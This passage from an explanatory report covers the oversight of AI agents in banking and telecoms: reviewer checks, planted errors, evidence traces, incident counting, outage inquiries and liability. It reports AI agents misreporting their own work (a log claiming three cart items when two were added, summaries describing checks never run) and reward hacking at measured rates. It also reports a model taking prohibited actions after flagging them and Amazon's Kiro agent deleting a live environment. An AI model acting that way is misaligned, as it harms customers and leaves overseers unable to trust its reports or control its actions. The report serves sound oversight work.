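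The quality of the risk score can matter more than a small difference in the agent's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases with the first system and 29.6% with the second. Presumably the second was better at identifying the cases it was likely to get wrong.

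Planted errors measure the reviewers themselves. Suppose the bank slips 50 files with deliberate mistakes into the reviewers' queue and they catch 10, or 20%. If they also found two real errors, the bank can estimate the total:

2 / 0.20 = 10 real errors, of which 8 got through

This estimate is rough because, with 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. That would put the total number of real errors between 6 and 18, even before allowing for luck in finding the two. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, such as an outdated hourly rate rather than a payment to "Test Customer". The bank has to block any payment the planted files would trigger, in case nobody catches them. A telecom operator can run the same kind of test by planting proposed network changes that its software will refuse to carry out.

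Planted errors also help by making errors less rare. Reviewers who know that some files contain a deliberate mistake have a reason to keep looking, and the bank can show them what they missed afterwards.

A reviewer can also judge the case before seeing the agent's answer. *Trusting the Tool* notes that this reduces over-reliance on AI. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) illustrates the possible gain with a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is:

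0.20 × 0.40 = 8%

The paper treats the other 92% as reliability, which is too optimistic. When the person and the AI disagree, someone still has to work out which is right. Their errors are also unlikely to be independent, since an outdated contract can mislead the person as easily as it misleads the AI.

Judging every case twice takes about as much work as having no agent, so it suits a small sample and the decisions that could do the most harm. The other cases can get a quicker check. For example, before opening the draft on the security company's bill, the reviewer could write down which hourly rate applied on 20 June. This takes a few minutes, requires looking at the amendment and keeps the reviewer in practice.

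### Agents that check other agents

According to an article in ABA Banking Journal (2025), expert review must come from a person, not another agent. Research gives some support for this caution, although the results depend heavily on the model and the task. A second agent does have the advantage that it can read every file without getting tired.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, such as a limited budget. Each wrong recommendation broke one requirement, and the evidence always included a customer review that exposed the problem. Across 4,551 judgements, the models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, even when the recommendation came with a false claim that someone had verified the broken requirement.

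The strictest model wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations when they came with no explanation, and 96% when they came with the most elaborate one. At the 58% rate, a bank's checker would send 574 of 990 correct files to people unnecessarily. The false rejection rates of the two strongest models, both versions of Claude Opus, changed little as the explanations grew longer. Labels showing which restaurant each review described reduced false rejections considerably. A bank should test its checker on correct files as well as faulty ones, and give it evidence that names the customer or contract concerned.

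Finding errors is harder when the checker has to search for the evidence. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes a test of whether a model could find errors that researchers had planted in data people had extracted from published studies. The model flagged one of ten wrong publication dates and none of 40 swapped entries. Twice, it cited a page number for text that the researchers had inserted at random. Newer models would probably do better, but the test shows why a checker's citations also need to be verified.

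Requiring the checker to fill in a longer record may not help. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026), two small models had to copy out a key figure before deciding. This raised one model's exactly correct answers from 24 to 34 out of 288 but lowered the other's from 23 to 17.

Agents working in teams may also leave mistakes for each other to fix. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not meet both targets. The researchers measured safety by the share of sepsis cases caught.

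The experiment covered five Claude models, with about 30 runs of each arrangement. The team's safety score was lower than that of a single agent using the same model by 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6. The gap was 5 points or less for the other two models. More capable models had larger gaps on this task, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation.

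Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to improve the teams. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, whether the reviewer was a colleague, the manager or a dedicated agent, and instructions to focus on safety did not change this. These are the average gains on the sepsis task from some other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Gain in safety score over the ordinary team |
|---|---|
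| Group chat | 13 points (possibly due to chance) |
| Written safety specification | 15 points |
| Named safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points |

One of the eight programmers was made safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and able to change any file. Having a safety lead worked well on average, but how well varied by model. Combining the lead with a written specification was the most reliable arrangement on both tasks.

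The records of the runs suggest that the gap arose because agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. These three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the human tendency to assume that someone else will step in. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap on the news task.

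The two goals conflicted by design, so a low safety score partly reflects a choice to save money rather than a mistake. The study also tested only Claude models. Still, a bank's agents could easily fail in the same way. If one agent reads invoices and another drafts the findings, the second may notice that an amount seems to be in the wrong currency but leave it alone because currencies are the first agent's job. It seems sensible to make one agent responsible for the whole file and let it reopen any step. A telecom operator could do the same for agents that each cover one part of the network.

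### Why reviewers need the evidence trace

An agent's summary may describe a check that never took place. An agent that has to search a sanctions list for a customer may report "no match found" whether it searched correctly, misspelled the name or skipped the search. The evidence trace shows which name the agent searched for and what the search returned.

Some models cheat on tasks much more often than others. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published tests of "reward hacking", in which an agent passes a check without properly doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 was at 50.9%.

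These percentages come from 25 scenarios and are not error rates for compliance or network work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% on another test, CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest rate among the models the article names, and Grok's was 78%. The choice of model clearly matters, but even the model that cheats least needs checking. If 1,000 files each gave an agent one opportunity to cheat, then at a rate of 0.8%, eight files would contain a check that only appeared to have happened.

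The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating by having a model read the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions. AISI treats the cheating rates it found as minimums because the model may miss some cases. The Decoder reports that in these tests GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. A reviewer who read only the final answer could miss both the concern and the action.

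The trace has to contain what other systems returned, not just the agent's description of it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent to order a pizza, among other tasks. In one attempt, the agent reported in its log that it had added three items to the cart, and the user believed it, but the browser showed only two. The equivalent evidence is the ledger's response for a bank and the router's response for a telecom operator.

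A complete trace can be far too long to read. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found detailed lists of steps overwhelmed people, while summaries could hide the errors. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified this by saying the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than with the old display. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to test a review screen with planted errors before relying on it.

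*Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out from scratch. Links from the agent's claims to their sources make checking easier, because the reviewer can open the few that decide the case. For the security company's bill, the reviewer can check the amendment's start date and the ledger entry for the earlier payment, and for the valley's slow masts, the main router's settings.

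If the agent left out a check, there is no link to click on. Ordinary software can flag the omission by comparing the trace with the list of required checks. This would catch the missing credit-history check in the earlier credit application example.

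## Recording incidents and estimating failure rates

An evidence trace shows what happened in one case. To estimate how often an agent makes errors, a bank or telecom operator also has to count the agent's errors and divide by the number of cases the agent handled. The count includes both incidents, which reached a customer, a regulator, a payment or a live network, and near misses, which a gate or a reviewer stopped first.

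### What to count

Suppose an operator's agent proposes 280 network changes in a month. The approval gate blocks 30, and engineers later judge that 24 of the blocked changes would have been mistakes. The other 250 go ahead. Staff reverse ten of these, six because they were mistakes and four because a failed mast had come back and they were no longer needed. Engineers then recheck 60 of the remaining 240 at random and find three more mistakes.

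Three in 60 is 5%, so around 12 of the 240 changes were probably wrong. Depending on which errors the operator counts, it gets very different rates:

| What the operator counts | Errors | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes that staff reversed | 6 | 250 changes | 2.4% |
| All wrong changes, including the estimate from the recheck | About 18 | 250 changes | About 7% |
| All wrong proposals, including near misses | About 42 | 280 proposals | About 15% |

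An operator that counted only reversals would find a third of the errors. The estimate from the recheck is rough, since three mistakes in a sample of 60 are compatible with anything from 3 to 33 among the 240. It is still more useful than an exact count of reversals because it includes errors that nobody noticed.

The near misses show how much the operator depends on its gate. Without the gate, the network would have received about 42 wrong changes instead of 18. If the gate blocks nothing the following month, the agent may have improved or the gate may have stopped working, and the operator should find out which.

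All 18 wrong changes are incidents because they reached the live network, but most may have done no harm. The log should therefore record harm separately, for example as customers multiplied by minutes without service, or as dollars paid in error. It should also give the worst incident, because an average over 17 harmless changes and one serious outage doesn't accurately describe any of them.

Time to detection should run from the agent's action to the moment someone recognises the error. The average can mislead because it includes only errors that have been found. If a bank discovers nine wrongly closed alerts within a week and never discovers a tenth, its average still looks excellent. Recording how each error came to light helps show whether the bank is finding errors itself or hearing about most of them from customers or the police.

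Even a careful recheck will miss some errors. In the earlier example, an agent closed 8,830 of 10,000 alerts, ten of them wrongly. If the bank rechecks a random tenth of the closed alerts, it will find one of the ten errors on average, but it has a 35% chance of finding none.

### The rule of three

A clean record may mean that the agent is reliable or that it hasn't done enough work yet to fail. If each action fails with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, the probability of *n* actions in a row without a failure is:

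(1 − p)ⁿ

By the usual convention, a failure rate is implausibly high if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly:

p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 actions without a failure. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 actions without a failure. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian took more than 100 actions in its first month, so even if none had failed, a failure rate of nearly 3% would have remained plausible.

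The rule assumes that staff notice every failure. If they notice only half, the highest plausible rate doubles:

| Actions with no failure noticed | Highest plausible rate if staff notice every failure | If they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 actions if none fail, or about 4,700 if one does. At 250 changes a month, a single failure therefore extends the count from 12 months to 19. The operator will probably have replaced the model by then, and the count has to start again.

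Treating an agent's decisions as independent is also a strong assumption. If an agent closes 1,000 alerts based on the same misreading of a rule, all 1,000 decisions are right or wrong together, so they provide little more evidence than one decision. The actions also have to be of the same kind, since 3,000 safe antenna tilts are very little evidence that changes to a central router are safe. For rare and severe failures, most live records will be too short to establish safety, so an operator has to rely mainly on limits, gates and tests away from the network.

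### What is public

The bank and operator announcements covered in earlier sections contain no incident rates for agents. The closest figures are success rates for diagnosis, such as 98.3% at China Unicom, which assessors verified, and more than 90% at Indosat. A wrong diagnosis becomes an incident only if someone acts on it, and neither announcement reports what happened after the failed diagnoses.

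Public databases can't fill this gap. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draw mainly on news reports, which tend to cover failures that customers can see. A chatbot's absurd advice to a customer may well make the news, but an agent's wrongly closing an alert almost certainly won't. These databases can show that a type of failure has happened somewhere, but not how often, because they don't record how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

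Error rates would also be hard to compare between companies, because one bank might count a misspelled name in a draft as an error while another counts only wrong decisions. To be useful, a published rate would need to include the definition of an error, the number of cases, and the share of cases that someone rechecked.

### What companies have to report

Banks and telecom operators must already report serious disruptions to the authorities, whatever the cause. The US rules for mobile operators in this table come from *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator. The EU rules are the NIS2 cybersecurity directive for telecom operators and the Digital Operational Resilience Act for banks.

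| Who reports | What they report | First notice | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mobile operators | Outages of at least 30 minutes that could affect 900,000 user minutes or an emergency call centre, among other triggers | 120 minutes after discovery | Within 72 hours and 30 days of discovery |
| EU telecom operators | Significant incidents | 24 hours after becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, then a final report a month later |
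| US banks | Serious computer incidents, including failed upgrades | 36 hours after determining that one has occurred | None under this rule |
| EU banks | Major technology incidents | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware | 72 hours after the first notice, then a final report a month later |

Many agent errors would fall below these thresholds. If an agent's bad change cut off 20,000 US customers for 40 minutes, the total would be 800,000 user minutes. That is below the US threshold of 900,000, so the operator would not have to report it on that ground. A wrongly closed money-laundering alert probably wouldn't qualify under either of the bank rules, because no system has stopped working.

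An incident report may not show that an agent was involved. The US bank rule doesn't prescribe a form, so a bank can give notice by phone or email and decide whether to mention an agent. The EU form for banks sorts root causes into malicious actions, process failures, system failures, human errors and external events. If an agent misreads an outdated procedure and an employee approves the result, the bank could reasonably classify the cause as a process failure, a system failure or a human error. Under NIS2, an operator reports the likely root cause, which it could describe as a configuration error without saying who or what made it.

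A simple improvement would be to ask in every report whether an AI system recommended, wrote, approved or carried out the change. Regulators could then count incidents involving agents even if companies still disagreed about the causes.

The public would still see little of this. The FCC presumes that outage reports are confidential because they contain sensitive network details. Most of what the public learns comes from inquiries into the largest outages.

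### Three outages without an agent

Three such inquiries offer a baseline for ordinary human and software error. None of these outages was an agent failure.

| | AT&T, February 2024 | Optus, September 2025 | Telstra, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work under way | Adding equipment to expand the network | Upgrading a firewall | Replacing a timing unit |
| What went wrong | An employee configured the equipment incorrectly | Engineers isolated the firewall without diverting emergency calls | The unit sent out a date in 2006 |
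| Time until the operator noticed | Not reported | About 13 hours | About 90 minutes |
| Time until service returned | At least 12 hours | Almost 14 hours | About 9 hours for most contract customers, up to 3 days for some problems |
| Emergency calls that failed | More than 25,000 | 455 | More than 600 |

At AT&T, one employee configured the equipment and another loaded the change onto the network without the peer review that company procedures required. The outage began three minutes later. To stop the error from spreading, the network automatically disconnected every device, which blocked more than 92 million calls.

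Rolling back the change took nearly two hours, but full recovery took at least ten more. Once the network came back, millions of phones tried to register at once and overwhelmed the registration systems. An operator that logged only the time to rollback would have recorded a two-hour outage. A similar surge could follow an agent's mistake, so a rollback plan should cover what customers' devices will do when the network returns.

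The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024) concluded that established practices would probably have prevented the AT&T outage or made it less severe. These practices, all of which had existed for almost a decade or longer, include testing a change before and after making it and having a documented plan for reversing it. AT&T has since adopted procedures that prevent maintenance from starting until the required peer reviews are confirmed complete. This approval gate would work equally well for changes proposed by an agent.

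### Optus and the sixteenth firewall

The Australian operator Optus asked its supplier Nokia to upgrade 18 firewalls. The first 15 upgrades went well. During the sixteenth, the network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number. Michael West Media's *'Mistakes, gaps' during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* reports that 455 of 605 emergency calls from the affected areas failed.

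Fifteen successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 20% by the rule of three (18% by a more exact calculation). The sixteenth upgrade also differed from earlier ones. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post about the independent review that Kerry Schott led for Optus's board, explains that the engineers hadn't isolated the equipment in the previous six upgrades of this type. This time an engineer had doubts about the procedure and isolated the firewall as a precaution. The earlier successes therefore provided no evidence about the step that failed. An agent's record can mislead in the same way if the agent uses a new sequence of steps for a familiar task.

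The Schott review lists ten mistakes and attributes them to a lack of care and a failure to follow procedure. The blog Surfing Complexity objects that the engineers did follow the procedure they had chosen, a 2022 version that didn't include diverting the traffic. Three reviewers had missed the omission. The blog criticises the review for not finding out why the engineers chose that version, or why it made sense to them at the time.

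The criticism of "human error" as an explanation seems right, and it applies equally to "agent error". If the log records only that the agent chose the wrong procedure, the operator may replace the model without removing the outdated document that led to the error, and the next model may use it too. The log needs to include the documents the agent read, their versions and any alternatives it considered.

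Telecom errors usually show quickly, but this problem went unnoticed for a long time. Alerts fired during the upgrade, but Nokia's engineers took them for a side effect of the work. Optus's staff asked Nokia about the alerts and investigated no further. Optus also monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure in a few regions. An agent that checks its repair against a national average would miss such a failure too.

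Even the number of failed calls varies by source. The Nightly's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports about 600, while ACMA (2026), Australia's communications regulator, has taken Optus to court over alleged breaches on 1,005 occasions. The totals may cover different areas, or count repeated attempts instead of callers. An operator that reports harm should state the area covered and whether it counts attempts or callers.

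### Telstra and the warning nobody logged

The Telstra outage began with maintenance on the system that supplies the time to the rest of the mobile network. Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), an external review that Telstra commissioned, traces the problem to a GPS card in Melbourne. The card lacked a software update, so when engineers replaced the unit around it and the card restarted, it calculated a date in November 2006.

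Other equipment was supposed to be safe because it compared several clocks and accepted the time most of them agreed on. But Telstra had changed the design in 2020 so that the clocks could copy one another. Once the wrong date had spread, most of the clocks agreed on 2006, and the equipment accepted it. Several agents can likewise agree on a wrong answer if they rely on the same outdated contract.

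A good log might have prevented this. In October 2025, the Melbourne clock kept losing contact with its source in Sydney. Staff switched on the GPS card as a substitute and the alarms stopped, but nobody opened a ticket to find out why the connection was failing. An agent that closes a ticket as soon as the alarm stops would also leave the cause uninvestigated, so the log should distinguish workarounds from repairs and keep the ticket open after a workaround.

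Telstra had another warning in early 2026, when the supplier told it that the equipment needed to be upgraded or replaced. Telstra has admitted to a government inquiry that it ignored this warning, according to TelecomTV's *What's up with… Telstra, Verizon, AT&T*. It had rated the July change at its highest level of risk, but reviewed it poorly and did not check afterwards that the unit was sending the correct time. By the time the damage became clear, the two engineers who had done most of the work were on a mandatory rest break, and the support staff could find no information about the change.

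IBTimes UK's *Telstra Outage Update* reports that some emergency calls were still failing that evening, after the main fault had been repaired, because of a second problem with the same origin. Telstra made 639 welfare checks on people whose emergency calls had failed. It referred 170 cases to the police, and seven people said they needed help. Following up on individual cases like this measures harm much better than counting failed calls.

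### What the baseline can and cannot do

These inquiries can't show whether agents would be more or less reliable than people. A comparison would need failures per change, and the AT&T and Telstra reports don't give the number of changes the companies make without trouble. Optus had one failure in 16 upgrades, but with so few upgrades the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 30%. The one-in-16 figure is also likely to be too high, because the public knows about these upgrades only because one failed.

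An operator can measure its own baseline by logging engineers' changes the same way it logs the agent's. It should compare changes of similar difficulty, since an agent that handles only routine antenna tilt adjustments ought to have a lower failure rate than engineers who change central routers.

The inquiries are more useful as a source of tests. An operator could give its agent a procedure that omits the traffic diversion, a clock that disagrees with a trusted source, or a change that never had its peer review, and see whether the agent stops.

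### JPMorgan: a bug, a patch or AI

It can be hard to establish whether AI played any part in an outage. On 16 November 2026, JPMorgan customers across the US had trouble withdrawing money, opening their accounts and completing transactions for several hours (Mack, Casiano and Curto, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage*, Fox Business). Payments between JPMorgan and other banks also slowed.

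JPMorgan blamed a software bug in "on-premise hardware systems" and said there was no evidence of a cyberattack, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Are US Banks Reporting Outages* (2026). An FBI official traced the disruption to a software release from earlier that day, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, which cites Fox Business.

Others saw a link to AI. According to a Washington Sun report based on three sources and quoted in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026), Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency told members of Congress that attempts to fix security flaws found by AI had caused that week's technology outages. In Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026), security experts make a similar argument about the recent outages in general. They say AI has made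 flaws quick and cheap to find, so companies rush out patches without full testing. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

US officials were more cautious. The head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, called the JPMorgan outage "an isolated incident", though the agency planned to examine it more closely.

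These accounts could all be true. AI could have found a flaw, and engineers could have rushed out a patch that contained a bug. In that case AI would have contributed to the outage, but no agent would have made a mistake. In none of the accounts does an agent write or install the release, so on present evidence the outage shouldn't count as an agent incident.

### Amazon: a decision or a permission

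The dispute in the Amazon case is about an agent that had permission to act. In February 2026, Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh reported for Reuters on a Financial Times account of an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. According to the Financial Times, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption to a system used by customers.

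Amazon says the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It says the interruption was brief, affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of its 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. Amazon doesn't say in its statement whether Kiro deleted the environment.

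Both explanations can be correct. Narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, and so would a better decision by the agent. Amazon has since tightened the permissions by requiring peer review for access to live systems. But a company that classified every such case as user error would never record an agent failure, because someone always gave the agent its permissions. It would also lack the information to decide whether the agent is safe with those permissions.

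The two sides also disagree on how many incidents there were. The Decoder reports that Amazon employees told the Financial Times about a second one, involving a tool called Amazon Q Developer. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected its cloud business is entirely false.

A similar dispute followed outages on Amazon's shopping website in March 2026. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its systems for letting the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

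If that account is right, the tool changed nothing itself, so a log of agents' actions would not include the incident. Banks and operators that use agents only for advice therefore need to record which advice staff followed. Every incident record should list separately what the agent did, what a person did, and which control failed to stop those actions. A reader can then count agent incidents under either side's definition.

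The company should also keep every version of its incident reports. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report about a document Amazon had prepared for a meeting on the shopping outages. An early version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or hidden a problem. If staff have to give a reason for each change to a report, an auditor may be able to tell which.

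## Who is responsible for an agent's error

An AI agent can't pay a fine or compensate a customer, so a person or a company has to answer for its mistakes. That could be the reviewer who approved the agent's work, the manager in charge, the bank or telecom operator, the supplier of the agent software, or the developer of the language model inside it. Regulators usually start with the bank or telecom operator, which can often pass on very little of the cost under standard contracts.

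### A missed sanctions match

Suppose a bank's agent reviews sanctions alerts, and one of them concerns a customer with the same name and date of birth as a sanctioned person. The customer's file gives the date as 4/7/1971, meaning 7 April. The agent reads it as 4 July, reports that the dates differ and recommends closing the alert. An analyst approves the recommendation after 40 seconds, and the bank sends the customer's $80,000 abroad.

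The bank is liable under US law even if nobody there knew about the match, and regardless of whether the agent, the analyst or a supplier misread the date. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, can impose a civil penalty without showing that the bank was careless, although the bank's precautions and cooperation affect the amount.

A recent settlement involved several of these kinds of mistake. According to Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026), the bank settled 475 apparent violations from 2021 to 2025. These were the main causes:

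| What went wrong | Where the mistake arose | Transactions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments went through blocked banks | A vendor's directory, slow updates, analysts and an automatic rule | 403 | $14,340,100 |
| The system gave exact matches a low or medium priority | The design of the bank's screening system | 31 | $56,258 |
| The watchlist was out of date in 2023 | Human error at a vendor | 6 | $100,828 |
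| The watchlist failed to update in 2025 | The bank's own systems | 26 | $146,543 |
| An alert about a business owner went no further | A sanctions analyst | 6 | $340 |

Bank of America paid for the vendors' mistakes as well as its own. OFAC gave it no credit for cooperating or fixing the problems, partly because its answers were slow and incomplete.

The automatic rule in the first row is the closest to what an agent might do. When an analyst had cleared an alert as a false alarm, the rule released any later alert that matched it exactly. One wrong decision could therefore let through a series of payments that no analyst saw. An agent that learns from analysts' past decisions could repeat an error in the same way, and might also extend it to cases that only look similar.

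### What the $1.2 billion penalty was for

The sanctions settlement was a small part of the action against Bank of America. The US Treasury put the total at more than $1.21 billion, the third-largest penalty in its history. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which enforces the main US anti-money-laundering law, imposed $1.2 billion of this, including $750 million for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The OFAC settlement is in addition to the $1.2 billion.

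In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the bank admits that it willfully violated the Bank Secrecy Act from at least January 2018 to July 2025. To establish willfulness here, the government has to show only reckless disregard or willful blindness. It doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to help criminals or knew the conduct was illegal.

The central problem was a monitoring system called Event Processor. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), a law firm's account of the order, explains that the system gave each alert points and added them up for each customer or group. It opened a case only if the total reached 20 within 13 months. Staff had chosen that threshold by judgement, and the bank kept it until December 2023.

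The bank's own tests showed that the threshold was too high. Between 38% and 45% of the groups that scored just below 20 warranted a report to the authorities. In 2023 the global head of financial crimes had a senior manager repeat an unfavorable test, and the repeat test found the system "working as intended". After the bank lowered the threshold, a review of past activity found nearly 8,900 missed reports covering almost $4 billion.

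The bank also had too few people to investigate the alerts its system raised. Crowley and Priamursky (2026), in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, report the OCC's finding that 200,000 alerts had no assigned investigator in 2024. They say it is unclear whether the bank used AI, but describe its systems as following fixed rules programmed by staff. The failures in these accounts come from thresholds, an automatic clearance rule, understaffing and human decisions. None is an error by an AI agent, so the penalty shouldn't count as an agent incident.

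The case is still useful evidence about relying on automated monitoring. The bank had a system that anyone could read, tests that revealed the problem and staff who raised concerns, but took years to change the threshold. Crowley and Priamursky argue that AI tools carry an even greater risk because their reasoning is harder to check. That is true of a language model's reasoning, though an agent's evidence trace can sometimes reveal more than a score alone. More generally, testing protects a bank only if someone has the authority to act on a bad result.

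The bank's brokerage arm, Merrill Lynch, agreed to pay $7.5 million over hundreds of missed reports, and regulators found that it had left a known flaw in its parent's monitoring software uncorrected for years, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026). Merrill still had its own duty to report, even though it used its parent's software.

### The reviewer and the named manager

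In the sanctions example, the bank may discipline the analyst who approved the agent's answer in 40 seconds. Whether this is fair depends on the analyst's workload and the evidence on the screen. If the bank expects 90 approvals an hour, the analyst has only 40 seconds for each. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", meaning someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The experiments on reviewers suggest that blaming the analyst is also unlikely to prevent the next error.

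The manager has more control. US banks must designate someone to run day-to-day compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act, and regulators can penalize individuals as well as banks. In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank, $450,000. The bank had capped the number of alerts from its monitoring software, largely to match the number of investigators it had, and FinCEN found that LaFontaine had failed to act on warnings about the cap. A manager who limits how many cases an agent may escalate, just to keep the queue short, could face the same criticism.

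A manager can't safely rely on a supplier's assurances as a defense either. In 2023 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier running its move to a new computer system. The move locked many customers out of their accounts in 2018.

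Such cases are rare, and critics think that this weakens the incentive to fix problems. Aaron Klein, a former Treasury official, makes this argument about Bank of America in RSE Magazine's *Bank of America : 1,2 milliard d'amende pour gouvernance défaillante*. The numbers give it some support. When the bank lowered its threshold, it expected to need about 750 more staff. At an assumed cost of $150,000 each, they would have cost about $113 million a year, or $675 million from 2018 to 2023. The penalty of $1.2 billion is larger, but a bank that thought it had less than a 56% chance of getting caught would still come out ahead:

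675 / 1,200 ≈ 56%

This leaves out repair costs and damage to the bank's reputation, so the real incentive to comply was stronger. But the people who made the savings may have left by the time the bank pays, and then only personal liability would affect them.

A compliance officer who is personally liable for every missed match may refuse to use an agent that misses fewer matches than people do. Penalizing managers for ignoring test results, or for giving an agent more authority than the tests justify, makes more sense than penalizing them for each error.

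### The gap in the US guidance

US supervisors' guidance on how banks should control their models leaves out AI agents. The Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) on 17 April 2026. It replaced guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

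SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also says that a bank's own risk management should guide its controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover.

This can be read as permission to experiment. The agencies recognized that rules written for credit-scoring models might not suit agents, and left each bank to design its own controls. A bank can test an agent on hard cases and limit its authority without having to produce documents meant for a statistical model.

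The other reading is that banks are still responsible but no longer have a standard to follow. A bank has to decide for itself how much testing is enough, and an examiner may disagree after something goes wrong. Another footnote says that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The exclusion therefore wouldn't protect the bank that missed the sanctions match.

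The second reading seems the safer basis for planning, though the two differ less in practice than they appear to. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and a bank can't be criticized merely for departing from it. The duties to screen payments and report suspicious activity come from separate laws, which apply whatever software the bank uses. SR 26-2 also excludes simple rule-based software, so a system like Event Processor might fall outside it too, but that would not have spared Bank of America a penalty for missing thousands of reports.

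A bank can still use the guidance's methods for its agents, including validation before first use, monitoring afterwards, a list of all models in use, and "effective challenge" by experts who are independent and senior enough to force a change. If one of those experts had tested the sanctions agent on ambiguous dates, the bank would probably have found the error before it affected a customer's payment.

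SR 26-2 also acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code, data or methods, but still expects banks to validate vendors' products. Validation is harder when a vendor builds its agent on another company's language model, because even the vendor may not know how the model works or exactly what changed in an update. The bank can only test the finished agent from outside and repeat the tests.

In April the OCC (2026) announced that the three agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including agents. This may eventually lead to guidance that fills the gap.

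### The questions supervisors asked in October 2026

By October, supervisors were asking banks about agents directly. A Reuters report, published as Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), drew on six unnamed people. It reported that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had sent written and verbal questions to US banks of all sizes. The questions covered:

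- what limits a bank places on its agents, and what stops them from exceeding their authority
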